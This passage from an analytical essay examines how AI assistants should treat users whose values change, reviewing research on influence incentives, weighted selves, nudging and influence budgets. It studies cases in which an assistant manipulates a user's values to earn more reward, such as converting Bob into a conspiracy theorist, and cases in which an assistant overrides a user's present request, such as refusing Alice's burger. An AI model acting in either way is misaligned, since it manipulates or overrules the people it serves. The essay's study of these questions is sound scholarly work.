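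Carroll and colleagues take the example as a reason to distrust real-time reward, because they think an assistant should respect what a person wants when all their selves agree. Pettigrew's canteen, where the diner should order the sorbet menu despite preferring chocolate either way, supports the opposite conclusion. But the canteen seems harmless partly because the diner does the ordering. It is much harder to defend an assistant that makes someone easier to please while they object at every step than a person's own decision to become so.

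### The same figures in another story

The figures for Bob come from another example in the same paper, which Carroll and colleagues say has the same mathematical structure. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge gives her energy, and she then rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she would be tired and wouldn't want one.

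Many people who would protect Bob from his assistant would let the trainer nudge Diana. But an objective that uses only the figures must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a right answer, an assistant may be unable to find it from the person's reward functions and how they change. They don't think Diana's case is easy, since she may have good reason to want some peace, and a trainer that overrode her wishes could be paternalistic.

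A weighted average might avoid this problem, because its weights can reflect facts that the figures omit. If original Bob gets 0.7 of the weight and tired Diana gets 0.3, the assistant should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. The two pairs of reward functions are equally far apart, so closeness of values can't justify the different weights. The justification would have to come from something else, such as the fact that conspiracy videos mislead Bob but exercise doesn't mislead Diana. Burri raised this kind of extra consideration with Fernanda's portraits. The assistant would have to learn to recognise such facts in cases its developers had never imagined.

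### Keeping the weights or resetting them

Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's proposal as real progress but raise two difficulties. One resembles Moss's objection about present utilities. Original Bob's −100 may already reflect how happy he would be as a conspiracy theorist. If so, giving converted Bob a weight as well counts that happiness twice. Pettigrew can reply, as he did to Moss, that this leaves the weights open. But an assistant that learns from behaviour can observe only Bob's choices, which won't show how much of his −100 comes from concern for the man he might become.

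Reasonable weights can also lead to inconsistent plans if the assistant reassigns them at each step. Suppose it always gives 0.7 to whichever Bob is present and 0.3 to the other. It leaves original Bob alone at first, but then a friend converts him. The assistant now gives converted Bob 0.7, so a push scores 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 100 = 40 and leaving him alone scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−100) = −67. It should therefore keep him a conspiracy theorist. If it had kept its original weights, a push would have scored −40 and leaving him alone −23, so it would have let him recover.

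The drawback of keeping the original weights for ever is that the first self decides permanently. Besides letting old weights fade, Pitis considers keeping them for a fixed number of steps and then starting again. For example, an assistant could review its weights with Alice once a year. She couldn't cancel her diet on a bad evening, but she could at the next review if she still wanted to. This would suit people whose values change slowly. It would protect Bob only if his friend's influence wore off before the review.

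Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include Carroll, go further and argue that it is unclear what aligning an assistant with a person's preferences means once those preferences change. They would have developers aim instead at the ideal of a good assistant, with standards that everyone affected could negotiate and accept. Carroll and colleagues take some hope from the fact that, without using a formula to weigh one self against another, people manage to help friends whose values are changing. A good human assistant might tell Aneri what police work tends to do to people and leave the choice to her. It is less clear what such an assistant would do when Alice, who once asked it never to order her fast food, asks for a burger. Some people would expect it to refuse and others to place the order, so the negotiators would have to decide how much authority her earlier instruction should have.

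## When the assistant helps to create the later self

A friend who gives Aneri career advice has little control over what she will value in ten years, but an assistant she consults every day may have much more, which creates a problem for all the rules. Suppose the assistant uses the aggregate rule and gives her later self only a tenth of the weight. The police life scores 0.9 × 3 plus a tenth of whatever her later self would give it, and conservation scores 5. Once the later self's rating passes 23, the assistant should steer her into the police. A small fixed weight therefore won't protect her if the assistant can make her enthusiastic enough. If the assistant gives later selves no weight, it gains nothing by making her easy to please, but it also has no reason to help her acquire a value she doesn't yet want, such as a love of music that now bores her.

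### Approval that a nudge creates

Governments that try to influence their citizens' choices face a similar difficulty. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended steering people by changing how options are presented without removing any. A library cafeteria might list its healthy dishes first, because people tend to pick what they see first. Thaler and Sunstein wanted to help people achieve their own ends, so they proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". This is the judgment people would make after the nudge if they had all the evidence and unlimited time to reflect, and made no errors in their reasoning. Pettigrew adds that we should ask whether they would be glad of the nudge as well as the choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

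L. A. Paul and Sunstein later objected that a nudge can create the approval that is supposed to justify it. The citizen whom the government nudges into adopting a child is glad afterwards because he now loves the child. In Pettigrew's harsher version, the government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. The parent learns about this and is still glad, so the nudge passes the test, which applies gladness reasoning to somebody else.

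An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after the nudge. Pettigrew shows that this isn't enough with a case he calls Unhappy Parent:

| | Rating of the child-free life | Rating of the parent's life |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After remaining child-free | 120 | 128 |

This person prefers parenthood at every point, so a nudge towards adopting passes the repaired test. But he would rate his life at only 12 as a parent, compared with 120 if he stayed child-free.

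Pettigrew's own test also applies both before and after the nudge, but it uses the person's aggregate utilities, which average the utilities of all their selves with whatever weights the person thinks fit at the time. The nudge is legitimate only if the option it promotes has the higher average both times. Suppose that, before choosing, the unhappy parent gives his present self three times the weight of his later one. Adopting scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99 and remaining child-free scores 120, so the government should not nudge him.

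The test has a more awkward result for the happy parent. Before adopting, he rates the child-free life at 12 and a parent's life at 8. As a parent, he would rate them at 4 and 128. With the same weights, adopting scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38 and remaining child-free scores 12. After he adopts, the average still favours adopting if he gives his current self more weight than his past one. The nudge is therefore legitimate by this test, although Pettigrew began with the intuition that a government shouldn't nudge such a person into parenthood. Before the nudge, adopting scores higher unless the present self has more than 29/30 of the weight.

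Pettigrew can reply that the intuition came from looking only at what the person wants now, whereas his test uses the person's own weights for all his selves. This is a fair answer if the person has thought those weights through. But the self who supplies the 128 will exist only if the nudge succeeds, so the test doesn't fully answer Paul and Sunstein's objection.

In practice, the test would protect people mainly because it is hard to pass. A government would have to find out how much weight a citizen gives to each self. Pettigrew suggests working this out from the citizen's statements and past choices, and from those of other people. If someone says they can't recognise themselves in the parent they would become, they probably give that parent little weight.

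Many people have never settled their weights. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if there were strong evidence that they would, on reflection, choose weights that favour it. Without this limit, he argues, a government could shape its citizens' goals, which he compares to putting party propaganda in schools. He suggests that the same worry may apply to any actor with great power over a person's life. A company whose assistant advises millions of people is plausibly such an actor. The assistant could learn a user's weights much more easily than a government could, but it might also change them, for instance by often asking the user to imagine being old.

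### Whose autonomy counts

Pettigrew explains why telling the assistant to respect the user's autonomy, instead of giving it weights, doesn't settle much when values change. Many philosophers accept that our preferences come partly from our families and societies, and say that we are autonomous if we endorse those preferences on reflection. But a person may endorse a preference at one time and reject it at another. If people only have to endorse a preference while they hold it, an addict who approves of his addiction is autonomous, and so is Bob after an assistant has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If an earlier self must endorse the preference in advance, many people who change deeply are not autonomous, including contented parents who once wanted no children.

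It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the whole person. Philosophers often distinguish a person's autonomy in a particular choice from their autonomy over a whole life, so perhaps selves have only the first kind and the second belongs to the person. Pettigrew replies that a self can last for years, and that we would still have to decide which kind of autonomy matters more when they conflict. This happens if Alice's assistant obeys her earlier instruction and refuses to order her fast food, as with the worker's social-media app. Pettigrew leaves these problems unsolved.

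### Four ways to limit influence

Carroll and colleagues count an assistant as influencing someone if that person's values develop differently than they would have had the assistant done nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every plan that scores best on it influences the person. Four of the objectives they compare are meant to reduce or control such incentives.

All four protect the original Bob from his assistant. But Diana's figures are the same as Bob's, so all four also prevent her AI trainer from ever nudging her to exercise.

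Under the **natural-shift** objective, the assistant judges each step by the values the person would have had at that point without the assistant. Most people's values change anyway, so this doesn't tie them to their first set of values for ever. But those changes may be bad. If Bob's friends would have made him a conspiracy theorist, the assistant would have to serve the values he would have had as one. The objective also doesn't rule out all influence by the assistant. Without the assistant, Derek would go on wishing he were a poet, so it would have to push him into a life of poetry that he will hate.

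The stricter **constrained** objective allows the assistant to consider only plans that leave the person's values to develop exactly as they would have without it. Among these, it picks the one that best satisfies the person's values at each moment. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the best permitted plan is to do nothing. The constraint would also rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist, since both often change what their clients care about.

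Under the **myopic** objective, the assistant chooses whatever scores best at the next step, so it won't accept a lower score today to create a more easily satisfied user next month. Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons can be dangerous in simple cases with two sets of values, where the change is permanent and the assistant decides whether it happens. If the assistant can get a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, real-time reward will favour the change once the horizon is long enough. Suppose that leaving someone alone scores 10 at every step, while changing them scores −100 once and 12 at every later step. Leaving them alone has the higher total over any horizon up to 55 steps, and the totals are equal at 56. Over 57 steps or more, changing them scores higher.

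But short horizons create incentives of their own. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes readers trust the site less later, and a system that looks only one step ahead ignores the lost trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A myopic assistant also does badly if it meets Bob after his conversion. Because a push pleases him immediately, it will keep pushing, although he would recover at once if it stopped. Myopic assistants are also of little use for tasks that require looking ahead, such as planning a career.

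The last proposal allows influence if no self objects. Carroll and colleagues call a plan **unambiguously desirable** if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of values the person could reach. From these plans, the assistant picks one that it can't improve by one set of values without making it worse by another. This rule lets the assistant change people for the better. It could help someone overcome a fear of flying, for instance, if they would be pleased with the result under both their old and their new values.

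The problem is that every reachable self has a veto, including selves who will never exist and selves whom nobody should want to please. If a student could become either an honest accountant or a contented fraud, the fraud could veto lessons in professional ethics. For Bob and Diana, inaction is the only plan that no reachable self would veto. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when every other plan is vetoed, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system. This advice is sensible for Bob's assistant but seems excessive for Diana's trainer.

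Three of the four objectives also depend on knowing what would have happened without the assistant. This may be clear enough for a new app, but it is much less clear for someone who has talked to an assistant every day since childhood. Even "doing nothing" is ambiguous if the person would otherwise have used a competitor's product. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must choose between providing only uncontroversial benefits, which favours inaction, and judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, which risks getting it wrong.

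### Rules for how values may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept the second option. They argue that people form many of their preferences by using tools and dealing with others, so an assistant that talks to someone for years will affect what that person wants. They criticise the unanimity rule because inaction always passes it, so the rule would often recommend nothing else. They would have developers limit how an assistant may change its users, rather than ask which self it should satisfy.

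In their model, a person has several layers of preference at once: immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values. The assistant estimates how well the person's life will go and tries to improve it, subject to five constraints:

- It must not cause too much conflict between the layers, for example by feeding an urge that undermines a commitment.
- The person must not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events when they look back from the end.
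- It must not move the person's preferences too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- It must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The constraint on factual errors is a real improvement, because it would stop Bob's assistant from misleading him but let Diana's trainer nudge her. The constraint on looking back is much weaker by itself, because converted Bob would approve of everything that happened to him, for the same reason that the happy parent approves of the nudge.

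The limit on influence is the most direct answer to the problem of manufactured selves. Kanwal and Tran express it as a budget, *B*:

Σ over times *t* of (distance at *t* between the person's expected preferences with the assistant and under the baseline) ≤ *B*

Suppose we could measure how much Alice cares about her health on a scale from 0 to 1. She would stay at 0.60 without the assistant, but with it she would fall to 0.58, 0.55 and 0.50 over three months. The distances are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, which add up to 0.17, so a budget of 0.15 would rule this plan out.

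Under this formula, even a small change uses up more of the budget every month it lasts. If Alice settled permanently at 0.58, the assistant would exceed a budget of 0.15 in the eighth month, although nothing had changed since the first. A fixed budget therefore leaves little room for lasting growth over a long life. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to raise Alice to 0.90 or lower her to 0.30 would have no measured influence, because her average would still be 0.60.

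Kanwal and Tran add a second limit meant to control the speed of change, but it caps the distance from the baseline at each moment. It therefore allows a sudden jump to just below the cap and forbids a slow drift that eventually passes it. These faults look fixable. One could count only new movement against the budget and measure the distance separately for each possible future.

The choice of baseline and the size of the budget are harder to settle. Kanwal and Tran would let the baseline vary, so designers might compare an AI tutor with a good human tutor instead of with no tutor. They also admit that comparing the assistant with no intervention works badly when a person is already on a harmful path, as in addiction. Aneri could join the police with accurate beliefs, no inner conflict and no later regrets. If she did, and the assistant were confident about what she wanted, only the budget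 would limit how hard it could steer her. Someone would still have to decide how large a change in her values is acceptable, which is close to deciding how much her present values should weigh.

### Asking the user to explain

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) considers an adviser that helps people live better by their own standards. The adviser keeps two models of its user, one of who they are and one of who they would like to be, and gives advice it predicts will narrow the gap between the two. Lang calls the main difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" holds people to the values they started with, and one that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever they say they value now.

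A lapsed vegetarian might tell the adviser that they want to give up meat again, then ask it what to do when a generous host offers them a meat dish. Suppose the adviser reminds them of their aim, and they reply that this isn't who they want to be. Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser's model of the user may have been wrong from the start, the user's values may have changed, or the user may still hold the old values and be making an excuse. Someone who says they *never* cared about vegetarianism is probably correcting the model, and someone who says they *no longer* care is reporting a change, though a person making an excuse may say either.

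Lang's remedy is for the adviser and user to reason together. The adviser asks what the user was thinking and feeling when they rejected the advice, and whether they had found their aims too demanding before but managed anyway. It gives some priority to values the user has endorsed after reflection, and asks for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated than when it is small and easy to understand. The user has to prove only that they really hold the new value, not that it is good. The adviser can decline to update its understanding of the user, but it can't forbid anything.

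Lang suggests that feeling that one has betrayed oneself is evidence of weakness of will, and that feeling estranged from the old aim is evidence of a real change. Lang accepts that neither feeling is conclusive. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, but his guilt comes from values he would do well to lose. People who leave a strict religion may feel guilty for years after they have stopped believing in it.

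For Alice, this is better than either always refusing the burger or always ordering it. If she says she has had a terrible day, the assistant can remind her that she made the rule for days like this. If she says that over the past year she has come to care more about eating with friends than about her weight, the assistant has good reason to revise its model. But the procedure favors her earlier self. When the evidence is unclear, Lang would have the adviser leave its models as they are, so the earlier Alice's preferences prevail until the later Alice can explain what changed. This disadvantages people who change slowly and can't say why.

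The adviser may also cause the changes it is supposed to assess, which Lang calls the Interference Problem. If users think the adviser knows them better than they know themselves, they may believe its false description of their values and then change to fit it. The risk is greatest for people who are isolated or easily swayed. Lang answers that friends, advertisers and politicians already influence us, and that the adviser's influence would at least start from the user's own commitments and have their consent. An adviser could also be cautious by default and stick to plain factual statements. These precautions are reasonable, but an adviser that has spent years shaping someone is a poor judge of whether the resulting change is genuine. A friend or a second adviser who had no part in the change would be a better judge.

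### Conversations with an artificial future self

Researchers have already tested a system that speaks for its users' later selves. For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people in the United States, aged 18 to 28, who were undecided between two options, such as medical school and engineering. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. The control group thought about the decision as they usually would. The others talked for at least seven minutes to one, two or three animated versions of themselves thirty years older, each with an aged face and a copy of the participant's voice. Each older self had taken a particular path. In the group with three, one had taken a path that the system invented from the participant's goals, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering.

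| What participants met | Change measured | With older selves | Control | Reported *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| Option B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| Both A and B | Moved to A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and a new option | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

A *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the conversations had no effect. The results for two and three older selves are fairly strong. The evidence that a single older self pulls people towards its own path is weak, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the effect significant in their summary. The percentages for option A correspond to 7 people out of 38 and 3 out of 37. For these numbers, the one-sided test that reproduces the *p*-values for the two- and three-self groups gives about 0.17, not 0.068. The paper elsewhere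 gives the control figure for option B as 2.7 per cent.

Even the stronger results don't show what caused the change. Control participants could move on whenever they liked, so the others may have changed their minds partly because they spent longer on the decision. A new option might have been just as popular if the system had simply written it down. The study also measured people's intentions straight afterwards, not what they did or whether their values changed.

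The study's design matters more here than its percentages. The researchers had the system describe how each path could turn out well, so every participant met simulated older selves who were content with their choice. This is a form of gladness reasoning. A young person who meets a contented doctor and a contented engineer seems to have a good reason to choose either career, but the program produced the contentment, so neither figure shows what the participant would come to value. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a careers service could use such figures to favour employers who pay it, and they recommend showing people several futures by default. This would make the persuasion less one-sided without making the futures more accurate.

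All the groups, including the control group, felt more connected to their future selves afterwards. If people give more weight to selves they feel connected to, just asking them to imagine the future may change the weights that a nudger must discover to meet Pettigrew's test.

Some evidence about longer use comes from social media. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Polarisation is closer to a person's values than a choice between two courses is, but the study examined a social media feed rather than a personal adviser.

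### Whether a model can adopt someone else's patience

An assistant's own time preferences can also lead it to favour one self over another. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked twelve language models to choose between small sums of money sooner and slightly larger sums later, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They calculated each model's discount factor from the point at which it switched to waiting. They then told each model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and measured the difference.

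The largest possible difference was 0.33, between discount factors of 0.62 and 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to it. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. Some models gave the same answer whatever the instructions, while others gave widely varying answers to the same question. An assistant like these would manage a user's savings poorly, because it couldn't reliably act on the user's level of patience.

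Much newer models have since replaced all twelve, so the results are weak evidence of what assistants can do now. The task was also narrow, since the researchers asked the models about their own preferences over a few cents and didn't ask them to advise anyone. The method is still useful because developers could run the same comparison on a current assistant before letting it manage someone's pension.

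### What OpenAI tells its models to do

Developers also give their models written guidance about whose wishes to follow. One example is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for how its models behave. Under the Model Spec, models should consider a user's underlying goals and intentions as well as the literal request.

In most conversations, this guidance favours the present self, whose goals motivate the request. But it gives an assistant some room to question a request that conflicts with what the user wants overall. When Alice asks for a burger, the assistant has a reason to remind her of her earlier instruction if she is giving in to a craving, and to place the order if her values have changed. The guidance is harder to apply if the assistant has spent the past year soothing her worries about her health, because her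 request would then express goals that she sincerely holds but that the assistant helped to create.
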